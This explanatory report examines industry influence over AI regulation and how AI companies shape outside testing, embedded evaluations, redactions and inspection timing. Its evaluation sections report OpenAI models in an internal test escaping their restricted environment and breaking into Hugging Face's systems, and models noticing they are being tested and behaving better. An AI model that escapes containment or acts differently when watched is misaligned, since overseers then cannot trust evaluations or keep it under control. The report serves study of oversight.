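Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to meeting the test for capture. Companies worked to change the text, and it then changed in the direction they wanted. It is harder to say whether the changes went against the public interest. A common standard for two large states saves companies money that they could spend on safety, and Hochul presented the changes as a way to get one. That goal also explains the lower maximum fine of $1 million, which matches California's.

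California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, in 2024 after several large AI companies opposed it. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. When one state copies another's law, a company may not need to ask the second state for a concession it won in the first.

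When states copy each other's AI laws, companies don't always benefit. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies, a government relations firm. If other states follow Illinois instead of California, the audit requirement could return.

### What experts think capture would look like

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how industry might capture American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about three outcomes: no regulation at all, weak regulation, and regulation that emphasises some goals at the expense of others. The researchers counted how many of the interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

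| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The table counts what experts mentioned, so it cannot show how often companies use each channel or whether it works. The seventeen experts, who study or work in AI policy, may also have picked up the same ideas from each other. The study is more useful as a list of channels to investigate.

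The ranking fits what happened in 2026. The companies' text came first and the discussion was then about their four layers, so Zuckerberg did not have to lobby against a government proposal. Studies of public comments, such as the one on federal AI dockets, would miss this kind of influence.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can also influence regulation more subtly, through their safety work. When a company publishes an evaluation method or a technique for making models behave as intended, it may reduce a risk and also suggest that the industry is already managing it. Regulators then pay more attention to voluntary standards that the industry controls. They make a similar argument about privacy technologies such as encryption and synthetic data, which companies can use to place their handling of data outside existing law.

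Their paper analyses how such technologies can affect the law, but does not measure how often they delay or weaken it. It would also be unfair to assume that a company has bad intentions because it developed a useful safety method. If a company invents a good test, officials should want to use it, and keeping the test secret would not serve the public better. The danger arises when someone treats the test's existence as a reason not to require it.

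People have read the Accord's voluntary commitments in different ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu reads as treating the job as done. Speaker Johnson said that events had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The Accord gives people who dislike regulation a better answer to the charge that nothing is being done, though it did not cause the deadlock in Congress, which had failed to agree on a law before anyone drafted the Accord.

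### Whether officials have anyone else to ask

The usual reply to these worries is that officials know too little to write rules without the companies. Trump made a version of this argument when he told reporters how hard it is for outsiders to get into complex AI models, and an EPA official made much the same point about toxic air pollutants. The argument is partly right, because only the company knows how often its monitoring system raises a false alarm, what a control costs to run, or what went wrong in an incident it has not disclosed.

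The argument applies only to changes that depended on such knowledge. The European measure on other people's training data might have, because a company that buys data knows how hard it is to trace the data's source. Whether to list discrimination as a systemic risk is mostly a question of priorities. New York did not need advice from a company's engineers to choose between a maximum fine of $1 million and one of $10 million. Companies can say what they would do to avoid a larger fine, but they also have a reason to call it excessive.

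California's dropped audit requirement is a harder case. In 2025 a legislator could reasonably have wondered whether there would be enough competent auditors by 2030. A year later, six of the largest developers promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, three years before California's requirement would have taken effect. The promise does not show that the requirement was workable, because hiring an auditor of one's choice is easier than passing an audit that a state has defined. But it suggests that officials should hesitate before dropping a requirement that looks impractical at the time.

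Officials can also consult people outside the companies. After the 2024 veto, California's governor asked a group led by academics to report on how to regulate frontier models, and the report informed SB 53. In Europe, outside experts wrote the whole Code. Some governments now have staff who test models. Academics can be less independent than they look, since many rely on AI companies for money or computing power, which is why Wei's experts listed academic capture. Academics also cannot see unreleased models. But they can tell officials which of a company's statements are plausible, and a company is likely to be more careful about what it tells people who can check.

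Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture supports this last point, since the firm shares information only with a regulator that could do its own study. If the same is true of AI, governments that lack expertise have reason to hire experts quickly, and officials who let companies write the text in the meantime should expect to learn less from them. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government and non-industry funding for AI research.

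Disagreement between companies can fill some of the gaps in what officials know. When Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, it became harder for other developers to argue that no frontier company could accept it. The signatures on the European Code had a similar effect. Officials lose this source of information if the companies all take the same position, and at the signing of the Accord, Huang said developers were "moving together as one". Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, on a small technology news site, that the companies and the task force will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. A single channel is convenient and may help the companies share safety methods, but officials who use only that channel will seldom hear one company contradict another.

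The standards due on 31 January could therefore be informative even though the companies write them. If the six companies write them separately and share them with the task force, the strictest will show officials what at least one developer thinks it can do, much as S.C. Johnson's announcement did for aerosols. A common standard would more likely reflect what the least willing of the six could accept.

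## How AI companies take part in their own testing and inspection

An AI company often decides whether and when evaluators test its systems. It also controls what they can see and may have a say in what they publish. Evaluators who need the company's permission to do their work accept these terms. A food inspector in England does not face them, because a restaurant owner cannot choose whether the council inspects the kitchen and seldom learns the date in advance.

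### Testing before release

Outsiders have mostly tested new models shortly before release, by sending them questions and tasks over a connection the company provides. These testers include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced models. In 2026 METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

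Companies have reasons to agree to outside testing. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes such testing as a protection against self-confirmation and says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US and UK governments. But a company can also refuse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI, which had no power to require it. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

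Evaluators need a company's help as well as its permission. To find out what a model could do for a skilled attacker, they may need a version without its usual safeguards, which only the company can supply. The British institute has tested OpenAI models with the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests switched off.

Outside evaluators can't test an unreleased model by surprise, because the company first has to give them access. Advance notice probably does less harm here than in a kitchen inspection, where staff can clean up overnight, because retraining a large model takes longer. But the company can still choose which version to submit and how long the evaluators have with it.

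A more serious problem is that a test of the finished model misses much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies use models internally long before releasing them. The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't see by questioning the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested.

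Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do the deeper evaluations it recommends. But a test scheduled just before release would have come too late to prevent this incident.

### A benchmark that the company paid for

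Knowing a test's questions in advance can help a company more than knowing its date. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch kept most of them private so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

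OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that a contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the funding sooner. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

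There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it keeps a promise not to train on it. Its engineers might compare several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the known problems, or gather training material on the same topics. Either could raise the model's score without improving its performance as much on problems outside the test.

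In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the problems, less than in OpenAI's own test in December. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had used more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed, so the drop does not show that anyone cheated. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether these differences or tuning to the test explained the drop.

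Epoch's remedy was to hold some problems back from OpenAI, so that it could compare a model's results on those with its results on problems the company had seen. This comparison can detect memorised answers, but it could miss mild tuning. Suppose a company has seen 250 problems but not another 50, and its model would solve 20% of either group without any benefit from that access. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points between the two groups. Memorised answers would produce a far larger gap.

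Evaluators' secret test questions can lose their secrecy the first time they are used, because they pass through the company's computers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked AI companies whether they keep records of evaluators' exchanges with their models. One company said it would ask the evaluators for permission. Another offered to keep no records if evaluators requested it, where technically feasible. Evaluators who plan to reuse a test should settle with the company what records it will keep before they start.

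### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its employees, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could work. It focuses on the risks from AI agents that companies use in their own research. Outsiders can hardly judge these risks without seeing how the company runs and monitors the agents.

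The practice was new in 2026 and grew quickly:

| Start | Company | Evaluators | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Anthropic | One person from METR | Three weeks | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents |
| July | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days | The models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| By October | OpenAI | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents |
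| October | Anthropic | Six people from METR | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| November | OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| November | OpenAI | Transluce, an AI research nonprofit | Six weeks | The company's own tests of its models' behaviour |

The reviews of agent monitoring at both companies found weaknesses the companies had not known about. Anthropic fixed one within a day of hearing about it, so there was a clear benefit to telling the company immediately instead of saving the finding for a report.

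The Hugging Face investigation was harder. It was meant to take two days on site but took six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when the evaluators had more questions. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too many to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. They also could not question the model involved. Charnock and colleagues treat both this investigation and the first review at Anthropic as useful but narrow pilots.

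In September 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised a review team with ongoing access. Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk staff, and that the company encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

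OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The evaluators are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the evaluators have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

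Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask for others. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

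There is a decent reason for the second rule, since an employee may be wrong about another team's work and publishing a rumour could be unfair. Apollo may also tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But the first rule could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. The tobacco insiders who helped the US Food and Drug Administration would probably not have come forward if they had had to include their company in the conversation. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with their managers.

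### Four ways to choose the date

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing a review that does not run continuously.

An ad hoc review happens when the company and the evaluator both want one. It is easy to arrange and suits a first trial, which is how METR's work at Anthropic began. But a company may be keener to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. If so, a run of favourable reports would provide little evidence about the months between them.

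Periodic reviews, say every three months, take this choice away from the company and let evaluators check whether it has fixed earlier problems. A fixed schedule also gives the company time to tidy its documents and coach its staff. American nursing homes raised their staffing as an inspection approached, even when nobody had told them the date, and a company that knew the date could time its preparations more precisely.

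An event-based review follows a trigger agreed in advance, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, a serious incident or a change in what agents are allowed to do. This sends scarce evaluators where the risk has changed. But often only the company can see that a trigger has occurred, so the review depends on the company reporting it promptly. The company also has an incentive to read an unclear trigger narrowly.

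Unannounced reviews are the closest equivalent to a surprise kitchen inspection. The company would know that evaluators might come within some period, but not when.

Surprise inspections are hard to arrange at an AI company because the company first has to vet the evaluators, issue them laptops, set up their accounts and find people to supervise them. It may even have to pause or change a large training run. A food inspector needs little more than a thermometer and the right to enter. Companies are also less likely to accept surprise visits while inspection is voluntary.

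Much of this preparation could happen months ahead, though. A company could vet a pool of evaluators in January, keep their accounts ready, and let them choose a week in the spring, so that it would know who might come but not when. This resembles the warrant an American safety inspector obtains before the first visit, which settles the formalities without revealing the date.

Surprise inspections also add less when evidence lasts. If a company keeps complete logs of what its agents did, and the people under review cannot alter them, an evaluator who arrives in June can still examine what happened in March. Surprise adds more when evaluators want to see how quickly staff respond to an alarm, because staff who know an inspection is coming can easily respond faster for a week.

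### Why stay all year

Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be continuously present at AI companies. The companies often change their models, monitoring and what their agents are allowed to do, so a review can be out of date within weeks. Evaluators who stay can see changes as they happen, check that fixes still work, and begin investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. When there are too few evaluators, the researchers would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, but only as a temporary substitute.

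Achim and Knoepfle's model supports this preference. In the model, scheduled visits are most expensive where compliance changes quickly. Compliance at an AI company probably changes quickly, as it does in a kitchen, rather than slowly, as it does with a bridge.

Continuous presence also restores some surprise. Staff know the evaluators are in the building, but they need not know which logs the evaluators will open on a given day. The usual security measures weaken this advantage. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company-managed laptops and recording their activity, which is sensible when evaluators can see valuable secrets. But whoever reads those records can follow the inspection as it happens. The company could reduce this problem by having a security team keep the records and not share them with the people under review.

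The main difficulty is staffing, because few organisations are qualified to do this work and an evaluator who spends the year at one company cannot examine another. The company also has to host and supervise the team all year, although much of that effort is the same as for new employees.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

People who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their outlook, as some examiners at the New York Fed apparently did. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between reviews, and wait before taking a job at the company or a competitor. They admit that there may not be enough qualified people for rotation. Where rotation is impossible, the evaluators' colleagues who work outside the company could review the findings.

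Money is the more familiar threat to independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI also describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which makes the work look more like consulting than inspection, though it may still make the models safer.

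An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. METR was unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that its work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

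A careful author might drop such a weak claim anyway, but METR might have kept an equally weak one that flattered the company. An evaluator can write only accurate sentences and still give too favorable an impression. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the pressure to please the company, and neither does rotating staff, because the next evaluator will also need the company's permission.

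### What the company can cut from the report

Companies usually see a report before the public does. In the four-company pilot, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes to improve accuracy or add information. It told them it was notifying them, not asking for their approval. A short, fixed review period like this should let companies catch most factual errors without the long delays seen in British inquiries.

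Redaction rights vary much more:

| Agreement | What the company may remove | What the evaluators may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
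| METR's ongoing work at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | METR may describe the removals and say whether it thinks them justified |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |
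| Recommendation by Charnock and colleagues | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether the removals matter to the conclusions |

Some secrecy is reasonable. A full description of a security weakness could help an attacker, and details of how a company trains its models could help its competitors. But a company could also label an embarrassing fact confidential. Defining confidential information narrowly makes this harder, as does letting the evaluator object in public. Under the ongoing arrangement that Сизов describes, Anthropic also cannot veto publication.

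Letting evaluators describe redactions is valuable even when the company keeps a broad right to make them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its staff before the work has produced any findings, so readers can first see what the evaluators agreed to.

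METR has disclosed some details about redactions in its evaluations and reviews. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a staff member, said it had redacted details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these redactions had affected the conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. In another review that year, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report.

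By November, the redactions mattered far more. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

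In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Readers learned of this important disagreement even though redactions kept them from checking much of the evidence behind it. They have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters more as more of the evidence is withheld.

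An exit clause goes further than redaction by letting a company withdraw before the findings appear. In the four-company pilot, a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers of METR's report can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews, three of them find serious faults, and those three companies withdraw. If the withdrawals are not disclosed, the public sees only seven reassuring reports. Charnock and colleagues describe a milder exit clause, under which the evaluators would still disclose that a review took place, along with its purpose and dates. The public would then know that three reports were missing and could ask about them. An exit clause may be reasonable if it persuades companies to try something new, but it is hard to justify in a permanent arrangement, and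 the researchers ultimately want guarantees that companies cannot block publication.

They also want detailed reports at least every three months, and a published plan from the company for dealing with the recommendations. In exceptional cases, the evaluators could send a government body a largely unredacted version. This would let someone outside the company check the evidence without revealing anything to competitors.

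### Checks that a company cannot refuse

Laws can require some of what companies now grant voluntarily. The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the usual technical interface or by other means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

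The Act allows for consultation at several stages. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding information or access. A request for access must state its purpose, reasons and deadline. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure against it, but in urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also give the company a hearing on its preliminary findings.

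The Commission can insist on an evaluation, but its request gives the company advance notice. The Act's provisions on evaluating these models contain nothing like the surprise raids that Commission officials use against cartels. Advance notice may not matter much when the Commission is evaluating a finished model, but it matters more if the Commission wants to know how a company supervises its agents on an ordinary day. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but the companies arrange those evaluations themselves.

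According to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section that makes it publish its approach to managing catastrophic risks. The developer therefore cannot skip a year when it expects bad results. But it chooses the auditor, as under the White House Accord, and it could pass a compliance audit by following a weak plan.

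The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies across the United States. On 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by the news outlet Transformer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it that day, they would not have begun until June 2028.

Government evaluators would not need a company's invitation, so they would not face the pressure that METR describes. They could still grow close to the company's staff, or answer to managers who wanted to avoid conflict. Governments also find it hard to hire people with the necessary expertise, so they might employ the same few people who now work for private evaluators. A legal right of access for private evaluators would solve part of the problem sooner, provided the company could not choose which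 evaluators it received.

### When the model notices the test

Even if evaluators keep a test secret from the company, the model may recognise it. It can pick up clues that a situation is artificial, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, and then behave better than it otherwise would. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. The problem has since grown. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

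A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so evaluators cannot assume they are seeing its ordinary conduct. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR worried that such suspicion had weakened Anthropic's results. It still judged the risk of a catastrophe to be very low, partly because the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators embedded in a company can gather similar evidence before a release by reading records of how the model behaved while helping staff with real work.
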